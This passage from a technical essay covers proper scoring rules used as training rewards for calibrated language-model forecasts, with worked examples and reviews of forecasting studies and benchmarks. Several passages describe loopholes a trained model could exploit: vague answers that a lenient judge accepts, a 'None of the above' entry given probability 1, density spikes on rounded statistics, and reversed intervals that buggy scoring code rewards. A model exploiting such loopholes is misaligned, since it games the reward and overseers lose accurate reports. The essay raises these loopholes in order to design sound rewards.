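An exact comparison of strings would mark "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" wrong if the recorded answer were "Geoffrey Hinton". Chandak and colleagues therefore had a second language model judge whether the response and the recorded answer meant the same thing. They used a 4-billion-parameter model during training and a larger one, Llama-4-Scout, for the final tests. The two models gave the same grade to about 97 per cent of responses. The researchers also read the responses to the 207 questions themselves and agreed with the grades in over 95 per cent of cases.

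The remaining errors change what the reward elicits. Suppose the judge rejects a right answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b. The model then earns the higher payment with probability

r = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b,

and its best confidence is r instead of q. If both error rates are 5 per cent, an answer with a true probability of 0.9 should carry a confidence of 0.86, and one with a true probability of 0.02 should carry 0.068, more than three times too high. The distortion is worst for long shots, which are common on open questions.

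If the judge's error rates are the same for every answer, they don't change which answer the model should give, because r still rises with q. Error rates that depend on wording can change it. Suppose a precise name has a probability of 0.35 and a vaguer answer has a probability of 0.30. When they are wrong, the judge accepts the precise name 2 per cent of the time and the vague answer 15 per cent of the time. If the judge also rejects 5 per cent of right answers, r is 0.35 for the precise name and 0.39 for the vague answer, so the model should give the vague answer even though it is less likely to be right. Chandak and colleagues limit this problem by fixing the accepted form of the answer in each question, such as the full name in the official announcement. Their overall agreement figure doesn't separate wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections, so we can't tell from it how much of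 the incentive to be vague remains.

Exact matching, which Damani and colleagues used when training on HotpotQA, by contrast almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right answers in unexpected wording. If it rejected a fifth of right answers, a model that was certain of its answer should state a probability of 0.8.

### Several answers in one output

A model can show more of its distribution by listing several answers, each with a probability. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write K different answers with confidences after a single stretch of reasoning. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences. The model gets a separate reward for following the required format. A list that repeats an answer gets neither reward. On questions with only one right answer,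 a list whose confidences total more than one gets no format reward.

If answer i has true probability q_i and the model gives it confidence c_i, the average reward for a list without repeats, leaving out the format reward, is

Σ q_i − (1/K) Σ [(c_i − q_i)² + q_i(1 − q_i)].

Each confidence appears only in its own squared gap, so the model does best to report its true probability for every answer it lists. When only one answer can be right, the true probabilities total at most one, so an honest list stays within the limit. An honestly reported answer adds q_i(K − 1 + q_i)/K to the expected reward, which rises with q_i, so the model should list its K most probable answers. The reward is therefore strictly proper for the listed probabilities, and subtracting their total from one gives the chance that the right answer is missing, but not how that chance divides among the unlisted answers. When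 several answers can be right together, as in Puri and colleagues' medical questions, the reward elicits the probability of each diagnosis but not whether two diagnoses tend to occur together.

Averaging over the list also weakens the incentive. Overstating one confidence by 0.2 costs 0.04 with a single answer but only 0.013 with three.

The experiments used K = 3. Puri and colleagues compared the three-answer model with one they trained on the single-answer reward and sampled three times. The medical questions ask for plausible diagnoses given a patient's symptoms. The HotpotQA questions, again with some passages removed, each have one right answer.

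| Task | Trained to give | Right answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Calibration error, top answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Medical | three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |

Listing three answers found more correct answers and used about a third of the tokens, but it made the first answer less accurate on the medical questions. On HotpotQA, calibration was much worse. The reward is proper, so the cause lies in training. The right answer was among the three on fewer than 30 per cent of questions, so the confidences should usually have totalled well below one. Instead, the model kept writing confidences that added up to one. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong initial tendency to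 do so, which training did not change. If the confidences in every rollout of a GRPO group total one, the update has no better example to reinforce.

Wang and colleagues handle the leftover probability by adding a "None of the above" entry to the model's list of answers, which can be any length. They tested this on HotpotQA without the supporting passages and on medical cases with no listed options, again using the yes/no Brier score of the top answer's confidence. With prompting alone, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.609 when it gave one answer, 0.539 when it gave two guesses and 0.333 when it gave a full list. Without the "None of the above" entry, the full list scored 0.476. The entry made less difference for GPT-4.1, which scored 0.210 with it and 0.226 without it. After training, the small model scored 0.289 with one answer, 0.213 with two guesses and 0.189 with a full list, at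 nearly equal accuracy.

Listing alternatives can also lower a model's accuracy. On olympiad mathematics problems, where the reasoning usually leads to one result, the untrained small model got 73.4 per cent right when it gave one answer with a confidence and 67.0 per cent when it wrote a distribution, but training closed the gap.

Wang and colleagues' reward scores only the top answer. A reward that scores the whole list should give credit only for answers the list names. If "None of the above" can count as right, a model can name nobody, give that entry a probability of 1 and get a perfect score every time. One suitable reward gives 2c if the right answer is on the list, where c is the model's confidence in it, and always subtracts the sum of the squared confidences of all named answers. With one answer, this is OpenForecaster's Brier reward. With more, its average is Σ [q_i² − (c_i − q_i)²],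 where q_i is the probability that answer i is right and c_i is the stated confidence, so each additional honest answer adds its own squared probability. The model that expected a contest between two candidates would average 0.45 and the one with ten outsiders 0.275, whereas the single-answer reward gave both 0.25.

Chandak and colleagues left scoring every guess to future work. If every guess were scored, the "Unknown" problem would probably return among the less likely ones, because a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right adds only 0.0025 to the expected score.

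## Ordered categories and numbers

Some questions have ordered answers, such as how many times a central bank will cut interest rates or what next month's inflation figure will be. The multiclass scores ignore this order. Suppose the possible answers are five ranges, from lowest to highest, and the outcome falls in the lowest. One forecast gives that range 0.4 and the range next to it 0.6. Another gives the lowest range 0.4 and the highest 0.6. Both have a log score of 0.92 and a Brier score of 0.72, although the first forecast put its remaining probability much closer to the outcome.

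### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score (RPS) takes account of order by applying the Brier score to cumulative probabilities. With K ordered categories, let F_k = p₁ + … + p_k be the stated probability that the outcome falls in category k or lower, and let O_k be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)²,

where the sum runs over the K − 1 boundaries between categories. In the example, every O_k is 1 because the outcome is in the lowest range.

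| Forecast | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on the neighbouring range | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 on the highest range | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.44 |

Each term is the Brier score of a yes/no question, "Will the outcome fall in category k or lower?". The proof for yes/no questions therefore carries over term by term. If the forecaster's true cumulative probabilities are G_k, the expected RPS is

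Σ (F_k − G_k)² + Σ G_k(1 − G_k),

which is lowest when every F_k equals G_k. The cumulative probabilities determine the individual ones, so the RPS is strictly proper. Giving credit for near misses doesn't reward a forecaster for shifting probability toward the middle categories as a hedge.

Under the RPS, the penalty for misplaced probability grows with distance. Moving a probability of 0.1 from its correct category to one m steps away raises the expected RPS by 0.01 × m, but raises the expected Brier score by 0.02 at any distance. Confusing neighbouring categories therefore adds half as much to the RPS as to the Brier score, while confusing the two ends of a long list adds much more to the RPS.

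The RPS sum leaves out the last probability, so (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) gets the same score as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). When a model writes the probabilities itself, a separate check has to catch invalid vectors like the first one. Some researchers divide the RPS by K − 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The division matters if they add the RPS to other reward terms, but not if the RPS is the whole reward.

### From categories to numbers

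A number can be cut into ranges and scored with the RPS, but the result then depends on where the ranges begin and end. Making the ranges narrower and multiplying the sum by their width gives, in the limit, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual outcome y and 1 otherwise. The CRPS is the yes/no Brier score for "at most x", added up over every threshold x. Waghmare and Ziegel credit it to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and note that it is the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

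The yes/no question about American consumer prices in the first section uses only one of these thresholds. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.5 per cent. One model's forecast was a normal distribution with mean 3.9 and standard deviation 0.4, and another's had mean 1.0 and the same standard deviation. On the question "at least 4.0 per cent?", the first model gave a probability of 40 per cent and gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the second gave a probability of almost zero and gets a nearly perfect score. The CRPS also includes all the thresholds between 1.0 and 3.5, where the second model was confidently wrong, so the first model scores 0.24 and the second scores 2.27.

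A model therefore learns more from each resolved figure when the training question asks for the whole distribution than when it asks for a yes/no forecast. But the hundreds of thresholds don't give it independent lessons, because the same outcome settles them all. If a freak month puts inflation at 5 per cent, all the thresholds between the forecast and 5 push the model in the same direction.

### Expected distance and the normal distribution

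The CRPS has a second form that is often easier to compute. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

which is the expected distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the expected distance between two draws. The two forms are equal because a distance counts thresholds. The distance |X − y| is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separate X from y. A threshold x separates them with probability F(1 − H) + H(1 − F), and it separates two draws from the forecast with probability 2F(1 − F). Integrating over all thresholds gives

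E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ [F + H − 2FH − F(1 − F)] dx = ∫ (F² − 2FH + H) dx,

and the last expression is ∫ (F − H)² dx, because H is always 0 or 1 and so equals its own square.

The five ranges give a quick check if neighbouring ranges are one unit apart. The forecast with 0.6 on the highest range is on average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units from the outcome. Two draws from it differ with probability 0.48 and are then 4 units apart, so the average distance between them is 0.48 × 4 = 1.92. Subtracting half of that from 2.4 gives 1.44, as before.

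Without the second term, the score would be improper, because the expected distance to the outcome is lowest when the forecaster puts all the probability on the median. A model trained on that distance alone would learn to hide its uncertainty, as with the absolute difference in the yes/no case. The second term rewards spread by just enough that an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The expected CRPS of an honest forecast is half the average distance between two draws from it, so the best possible score is worse for an unpredictable quantity than for a predictable one, just as q(1 − q) is largest for a coin flip.

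For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Two independent draws differ on average by 2σ/√π, and working out the other expectation gives

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and φ is its density. The first inflation forecast has μ = 3.9 and σ = 0.4, and the outcome of 3.5 gives z = −1. The three terms in the bracket are then 0.683, 0.484 and −0.564, which add up to 0.602. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.241. scoringrules' *Parametric forecast distributions*, a documentation page for a Python library, gives closed forms for other families, including the Poisson distribution for counts.

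A point forecast has no spread, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, as Du notes. The same measure can therefore compare a single number with a full distribution. If the first model had answered only "3.9", it would have scored 0.4. It scored better, at 0.241, because its distribution included some uncertainty. For a quantity that can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS equals the yes/no Brier score. The CRPS is also twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels, which connects it to forecasts that consist of only a few quantiles.

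### The log score of a density

The log score extends to numbers by another route. A continuous distribution gives any exact value a probability of zero, so the log score uses the forecast's density f, the height of its curve at the outcome:

log score = −ln f(y).

It is strictly proper and still local, because it depends only on the density's height at the outcome. Du cites proofs that it is essentially the only smooth, proper, local score for continuous quantities.

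Suppose a third model expects inflation of 3.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the actual figure at 3.5, the scores are:

| Forecast (mean, standard deviation) | Brier, "at least 4.0?" | CRPS | Log score of the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3.0, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 11.1 |
| 1.0, 0.4 | 0.00 | 2.27 | 19.5 |

The CRPS and the log score rank the forecasts in the same order here, but the gaps between the scores differ in size. The 3.0 forecast was only half a point off, but that was five of its own standard deviations, so the log score penalizes it heavily. For a normal forecast, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance in standard deviations, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), which describes software for scoring epidemic forecasts,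 likewise finds that the CRPS handles outliers stably, while the log score is vulnerable to them and punishes overconfidence severely.

They also describe the CRPS as penalising overconfidence and underconfidence about equally. Du's comparison of a forecast that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor qualifies this. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and two forecasters have the right mean but standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Compared with forecasting the true distribution, the wide forecast's expected log score is 0.32 worse and the narrow one's is 0.81 worse. Under the CRPS, the wide forecast is 0.092 worse and the narrow one 0.046 worse, so the order reverses. Because language models tend toward overconfidence, this is a point in favour of training them with the log score, although the true distribution gets the best expected score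 under both.

The CRPS and the log score differ most in the tails. If a model gives zero probability to values beyond some point and their true chance is 1 per cent, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.0001 per unit of the outcome's scale just past that point, and by less further out. A model therefore gains almost nothing under the CRPS by distinguishing a one-in-a-hundred extreme from a one-in-ten-thousand one. The log score rewards that distinction much more, but its penalty is infinite if an outcome given zero probability occurs.

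Whether a score should be local is also disputed here. Du objects that the CRPS gives any forecast its best score when the outcome is the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast put there. Suppose forecast A puts half its probability evenly between −1 and 1 and half between 9 and 11, and forecast B has the same shape moved up by 5. If the outcome is 5, A scores 2.33 and B scores 2.58, so A gets the better (lower) score even though it gave 5 no probability and B put half its probability within 1 of it. I think this objection is weaker than it looks for anyone whose losses depend on distance, because B also put half its probability about 10 away from the outcome, while A put none more than 6 away.

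The CRPS also depends on the units of the outcome, so it is 100 times larger if the same inflation figure is forecast in hundredths of a point. An average over many questions therefore mostly reflects the questions with the largest numbers. The log score only shifts by a constant, ln 100 in this case, for every forecaster. Du shows that any smooth transformation of the outcome shifts every forecaster's log score equally, but can change how the CRPS ranks them. For example, if a share price turns out to be 100 dollars, a point forecast of 10 has a CRPS of 90 and beats a forecast of 250, which has a CRPS of 150. On a logarithmic scale the errors are 2.30 and 0.92, so the forecast of 250 wins. Anyone who uses the CRPS therefore has to choose the scale on which to measure errors.

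The density score can be exploited because a density has no maximum and official statistics are published as round numbers. Suppose an unemployment rate will be 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3 per cent, all equally likely. A flat forecast from 3.85 to 4.35 has a density of 2 and a log score of −0.69. A forecast with five spikes, each 0.0001 wide and holding a probability of 0.2, has a density of 2,000 at the outcome and a log score of −7.6, and narrower spikes improve the score without limit. The spikes deserve a better score, because they describe the true distribution more accurately. But the reward for knowing that the statistics office rounds to one decimal place would be far larger than the reward for knowing anything about unemployment. Under the CRPS, perfectly sharp spikes improve on the flat forecast's score by only about 0.002 when the figure is 4.1.

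The usual remedy is to fix a set of bins in advance and take the negative log of the probability in the bin that contains the outcome. With bins 0.1 wide, centred on the round values, both unemployment forecasts put 0.2 in the right bin and score 1.61. Binning changes comparisons between smooth forecasts very little, because the probability in a narrow bin is roughly the density times the width, and the width is the same for every forecast. The result is the multiclass log score, which can't fall below zero. It doesn't depend on how a forecast spreads probability within a bin, and it gives no credit for a near miss.

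### Numeric forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus uses a version of the log score that combines several of these safeguards. A forecaster submits a numeric forecast as 201 cumulative probabilities, which divide the question's range into 200 bins. Each value must exceed the previous one by at least 0.00005 and at most 0.2. If the range is closed, the values must start at 0 and end at 1. If an end is open, the forecast must leave a probability of at least 0.001 for outcomes beyond it.

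Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the score as the natural log of the density at the outcome, so higher is better, the reverse of the convention used here. To prevent extreme scores, the site adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density, on a scale where a flat forecast over the whole range has a height of 1. The minimum step of 0.00005 over 200 bins gives the same floor of 0.01. The maximum step of 0.2 allows a height of 40, though the FAQ gives the practical maximum as about 35.

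If the inflation question has a range of 0 to 10 per cent and lower scores are better, the forecast centred on 3.9 scores about −1.8. The forecasts centred on 3.0 and 1.0 are both at the floor and score about 4.6, so the floor removes the difference between a near miss and a large one. But because it limits the forecast instead of the score, it avoids the loophole that rewards a false claim of certainty.

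The cap on steps, which stops spikes on round values, also keeps forecasters from reporting their honest beliefs about quantities that can take only a few values. Suppose a central bank moves its rate in quarter points, and a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of 4.25 and 10 per cent sure of 4.50. On a range from 0 to 10 per cent, each bin is 0.05 wide and can hold at most 0.2. The forecaster does best to put the full 0.2 on both values, because the other 0.6 has to go elsewhere anyway. Someone who thinks the two values are equally likely does best to submit the same forecast. Metaculus has a separate discrete format for such questions. It scores the probability of each outcome instead of a density, scales the cap to the number of outcomes, and sets the floor at 0.01 divided by that number.

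When the outcome falls outside the range, the site scores only the total probability that the forecast put beyond that end, so inflation of 11 per cent and inflation of 50 per cent get the same score. The score stays proper because "above the range" acts as one more listed answer, but whoever sets the range decides how much of the tail is scored in detail.

Metaculus considered switching to a score that takes distance into account. In a survey, many users found it counterintuitive that the existing local score gave no credit for closeness, and many found the alternative unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, as in Du's objection. The results were fairly split, and Metaculus kept the local score. It says it prefers the log score to the Brier score in general because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10 or above 90 per cent, and it wants to forecast rare and consequential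 events.

### Training on speed-up ranges

Theory doesn't settle whether a language model learns more from a reward that accounts for the order of the outcomes. *GPU Forecasters* (May 2026) tested this. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a graphics chip. Automated searches for faster kernels spend much of their time compiling and timing candidates, which takes about 20 seconds per kernel in the Triton language and 150 seconds in CUDA. The researchers wanted a language model to predict which candidates were worth timing.

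The model receives a reference kernel, a candidate and the chip's specifications. It reasons briefly, then gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up relative to the reference, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5, 0.71, 1, 1.41, 2 and 4 times. The boundaries are spaced roughly by ratio, so there is no need to choose units separately. A candidate that runs at twice the expected speed counts as a similar error whether the expected speed was high or low.

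The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with three rewards. The first gave 1 point only if the predicted range was right. The second added to this bonus 1 minus half the multiclass Brier score, and the third added to it 1 minus the RPS divided by 7, which the paper calls CRPS. The bonus is proper, so adding it leaves the honest distribution optimal. Because the paper halves the Brier score, a forecast that puts all its probability on a wrong range scores 0, the same as unreadable output. The −1 given earlier for such a miss applies to the unhalved sum.

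The test set had 480 kernels from six tasks, spread about evenly over the eight ranges. The main measure, speed-up recovered, compares the fastest kernel overall with the fastest among the model's top 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent, ranked by expected speed-up under its distribution. Calibration error is measured on the probability of the top range. Forecast error is the average gap between the measured speed-up and a representative value for the predicted range. The rows below the first give changes from the untrained model.

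| Reward | Speed-up recovered | Calibration error | Forecast error | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.88% | 0.441 | 0.643 | |
| Right range only | −1.29 points | −0.031 | +0.118 | −812 tokens |
| Right range and RPS | −1.05 points | −0.025 | +0.100 | +184 tokens |
| Right range and Brier | +2.06 points | −0.106 | +0.130 | −982 tokens |

The Brier reward did best on the two measures that matter most for the search. The ranked probability score (RPS) reward, which takes order into account, did about as badly as the reward for correctness alone. The researchers call the RPS result unexpected because partial credit for near misses should have helped the model rank candidates. The pattern was the same over the full range of measurement budgets, with average changes of +2.10 points for Brier, −0.01 for RPS and −1.09 for correctness alone.

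The ranking result is weak evidence because there was only one training run per reward. The three repeats in the paper are three sets of answers from the same trained model, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Even between such repeats, the untrained model's speed-up recovered had a standard deviation of 3.85 points, larger than any of the changes in the table. The calibration result is firmer, because calibration error fell by 0.106 and the untrained model's error varied by only 0.011 between repeats. The trained model's error is still very high, at about 0.335.

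Training was also short, at 20 steps. Each step used eight rollouts on each of eight kernel comparisons, for a total of at most 160 comparisons and 1,280 rollouts. The theory guarantees the same best forecast for both rewards only at the end of long training, and after 20 steps the models were presumably still far from that point.

A difference in scale could explain much of the gap. A model that puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one loses 1 point under the halved Brier score but only 1/7 of a point under the RPS divided by 7. Equal probabilities on all eight ranges lose 0.44 on average under the Brier term and 0.19 under the RPS term. Both runs gave a 1-point bonus for the right range, so the bonus probably accounted for most of the difference between rollouts in the RPS run. That run would then differ little from training on correctness alone, and its results are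 indeed close to those of the correctness-only run on every measure except the length of reasoning.

The task may also have favoured the Brier score. Finding the fastest kernel depends on telling a candidate that is three times as fast from one that is five times as fast, and these are in neighbouring ranges. The RPS penalises confusing them only slightly, while the Brier score gives no credit for being close. The forecast error, which measures distance, rose least under the RPS reward, though the differences between the three runs are small.

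The researchers then used the Brier-trained model in real searches, where it screened four times as many candidates for the same number of timings. These searches found a faster kernel than the ordinary search on three of the six tasks, one of about the same speed on another, and slower ones on the other two, by 5 and 7 per cent. The researchers didn't run them with the untrained model or the RPS-trained one, so the results can't show which reward is better. A fair comparison of the two scores would scale up the RPS term until it varied as much between rollouts as the Brier term does, and repeat each training run several times.

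## Quantiles and intervals

Dividing a number's possible values into ranges requires someone to choose the boundaries in advance, which is hard when nobody knows how large the outcome might be. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of American deaths and hospital admissions, instead fixed the probabilities and asked each team for the numbers. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that case counts varied too much between places and weeks for any one set of ranges. The numbers that correspond to fixed probabilities are called quantiles. The 95 per cent quantile of next month's inflation is the value that inflation has a 95 per cent chance of not exceeding, and the 50 per cent quantile is the median.

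### The quantile score

For a level τ, a stated quantile q and an outcome y, the quantile score, or pinball loss, is

τ(y − q) if y is above q,

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at or below q.

At the 95 per cent level, the penalty per unit of distance is 0.95 when the outcome is above the stated value and 0.05 when it is below, so the forecaster does best to state a high value, but not an absurdly high one.

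To find the best value, suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome is at most q with probability G(q), and raises q by a tiny amount ε. With probability G(q) the outcome is below q and the score rises by (1 − τ)ε. With probability 1 − G(q) it is above q and the score falls by τε. The average change is

G(q)(1 − τ)ε − (1 − G(q))τε = (G(q) − τ)ε.

This is negative while G(q) is below τ and positive once it is above, so the expected score is lowest at the true quantile, where G(q) = τ. At the median both weights are one half, so the score is half the absolute error.

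Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) note in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that applying an increasing transformation to both the outcome and the stated value does not change the optimal forecast. An analyst can therefore score logarithms instead of raw values, and the forecaster should still report the same quantile.

A forecaster has little incentive to correct small errors in a stated quantile. If the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution, stating a 95 per cent quantile that is a quarter of a standard deviation too high or too low worsens the expected score by only about 3 per cent.

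### From two quantiles to an interval

A central 90 per cent interval runs from the 5 per cent quantile l to the 95 per cent quantile u. In general, let α be the chance that the interval should miss, so that l and u are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome falls inside, the two quantile scores are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). If the outcome falls above u, the sum is that same amount plus (y − u), and below l it is that amount plus (l − y). Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

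(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

The score is also called the Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. It is a sum of two quantile scores, so a forecaster does best by reporting both quantiles honestly. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, and the penalty is 20 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. *FinBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on financial returns, uses 80 per cent intervals, for which the penalty is 10 per unit.

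| Outcome | Interval from 2 to 4 | Interval from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

Either interval can score better on a single outcome, so the right choice depends on what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes in a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.6 expects a score of 2.5 from the narrow interval and 4.0 from the wide one. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the expected scores are 7.4 and 5.0.

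The effect of overconfidence on the score also depends on the level of the interval. The table gives expected scores for a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1, when the forecaster centres the interval correctly but may get its width wrong.

| Level | Half the honest width | Honest width | Twice the honest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 6.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 99 per cent | 21.3 | 5.8 | 10.3 |

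A 90 per cent interval gets about the same penalty for being too narrow as for being too wide, while a 99 per cent interval gets a far larger penalty for being too narrow.

Interval scores at different levels are not comparable. When a forecaster reports an interval honestly, the interval's expected score equals the average of the outcomes above its upper end minus the average of those below its lower end. This difference always grows as the level rises, so even a perfect forecaster gets a worse score at 95 per cent than at 80 per cent.

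### Many levels and the CRPS

A forecaster can state several intervals and a median m. The weighted interval score for K intervals is

[ ½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × (interval score k) ] / (K + ½).

Multiplying an interval score by its weight α_k/2 gives the sum of the quantile scores of the interval's two endpoints, and ½|y − m| is the quantile score of the median. The bracket is therefore the sum of 2K + 1 quantile scores, and the whole expression is twice their average.

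As the levels fill the range from 0 to 1, this average approaches the CRPS. A threshold x above the outcome y contributes (1 − F(x))² to the CRPS. This square equals the integral of 2(1 − τ) over the levels τ from F(x) to 1, which are the levels whose quantiles lie above x. A level τ whose quantile q lies above y therefore contributes 2(1 − τ) at each threshold between y and q. Its total contribution is 2(1 − τ)(q − y), which is twice its quantile score. Thresholds below y work the same way, with F(x)² and 2τ in place of (1 − F(x))² and 2(1 − τ).

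The inflation forecast from the previous section, with mean 3.9, standard deviation 0.4 and an outcome of 3.5, shows how fast the two scores converge:

| Quantiles stated | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|
| Median only | 0.400 |
| 25, 50 and 75 per cent | 0.310 |
| Every 10 per cent (9 quantiles) | 0.266 |
| Every 5 per cent (19 quantiles) | 0.253 |
| Every 1 per cent (99 quantiles) | 0.243 |
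| All levels (CRPS) | 0.241 |

The Forecast Hub's 23 levels are every 5 per cent from 5 to 95, plus 1, 2.5, 97.5 and 99 per cent. Averaging over them gives a score of 0.214 here, which is below the CRPS because quantile scores in the tails are usually small and pull the average down. The score is still proper, but it puts a little more weight on the tails than the CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues used these 23 levels to compare the two scores on 26 models from a 2016–17 influenza forecasting contest, and the scores agreed almost perfectly.

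The weighted score also splits into the average width of the intervals and the penalties for outcomes above and below them. Two of the influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, had intervals of similar width, but SARIMA's penalties were larger, so its weighted score was 0.35 percentage points against KCDE's 0.25.

### What these scores leave unrewarded

A score that depends only on a few quantiles can't distinguish two distributions that share them. Suppose one forecaster spreads 90 per cent of the probability evenly between 2 and 4, and another puts 45 per cent just above 2, 45 per cent just below 4 and nothing near 3. If both leave 5 per cent on each side, they state the same 90 per cent interval and receive the same score whatever happens. The 5 per cent above 4 could also stop at 4.5 or run to 400 without changing the score. The interval score is therefore proper for the whole distribution but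 not strictly proper. Scoring more quantiles pins down the middle of the distribution better, but still doesn't reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs about its shape beyond the outermost quantiles. For the same reason, Bracher and colleagues don't recommend estimating a log score from quantiles. With forecasts for some fifty American states, about one outcome a week would fall outside even a perfect forecaster's 98 per cent intervals, and the log score would then depend on the analyst's guess about the tail.

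The interval score also favours the central interval, which has equal chances of missing on each side and is not always the shortest. For a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the shortest interval with a 90 per cent chance of containing it runs from 0 to 2.30, and the central interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. The shortest interval has an expected score of 4.30 and the central one 3.97, where lower is better. Tyralis and Papacharalampous report a proof that no scoring function makes the shortest interval the best report. A prompt should therefore ask for the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles, because a model asked only for "a 90 per cent interval" could honestly give the shortest one and get a worse score.

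Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, is easier to understand than any of these scores but useless as a target. A model can get exactly 90 per cent coverage by giving nine intervals from minus a trillion to plus a trillion and one that is certain to miss. If a model earned one point for each outcome inside its interval, the best interval would be infinitely wide. Bosse and colleagues repeat the standard principle that forecasts should be as sharp (narrow) as possible subject to calibration, and the interval score combines sharpness and calibration in one number.

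Coverage closer to the stated level doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. In the influenza comparison, SARIMA's 80 per cent intervals covered 88 per cent of the outcomes and KCDE's covered all of them, yet KCDE had the better score.

### When stated quantiles cross

A model that produces each quantile separately can produce inconsistent quantiles. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of an opening share price with quantiles of 95, 105 and 100 at the 10, 50 and 90 per cent levels. The price can't have a 90 per cent chance of being at most 100 and only a 50 per cent chance of being at most 105.

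The quantile score already penalises crossed quantiles. If a forecast gives the value a at level τ₁ and a smaller value b at a higher level τ₂, swapping the two improves the total quantile score by (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b), whatever the outcome. In the share-price example the improvement is 0.4 × 5 = 2. A scorer can also sort the quantiles before scoring them. The score stays proper because an honest forecaster never states crossed quantiles, but the model then has no reason to learn the right order.

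Code for the interval score needs more care. Some versions compute the penalty as the distance from the outcome to the nearest point of the interval, which assumes that the lower end is below the upper end. If the ends are reversed, the width becomes negative, and a common way of calculating the distance ignores the lower end. A model could then give a lower end of one million and an upper end of 3 and score about minus one million when the outcome is near 3, far better than any honest forecast. Code that uses the interval score as a training reward must therefore reject or sort reversed intervals before computing the score.

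### How often models' intervals contain the answer

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the largest test of language models' intervals on future quantities. Qin and Andriushchenko adapted the method that Chandak and colleagues used for OpenForecaster to generate 1,000 questions from news articles. The questions have numerical answers and resolution dates from September 2025 to January 2026. Eleven models gave 90 per cent intervals after searching a fixed archive of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025.

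None of the models reached 90 per cent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 per cent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 and GPT-5.4 with 75.3. The open-weight models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 62.7 and 61.5 per cent. If the errors were normally distributed and the intervals' only fault were their width, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90 per cent, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times.

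Qin and Andriushchenko also computed the interval score on logarithms, so that questions with answers in the billions don't outweigh questions about percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals contained 68.0 per cent of outcomes but scored relatively poorly, because they were wide and often in the wrong place.

Coverage was much lower for large answers than for small ones. Most models covered more than 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of answers above 100,000, where several covered less than 50 per cent. A model could therefore reach 90 per cent coverage overall and still be badly overconfident about large quantities. Coverage also fell from about 86 per cent on questions where the model searched once to 65 per cent where it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions.

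Some of the questions may be too easy because a model can look up the answers. Of the three examples in the paper, one asks for the annual climate finance that rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had settled in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025, which was known within weeks. Looking up answers should raise coverage, so the shortfall in coverage on real forecasts may be larger than the paper reports.

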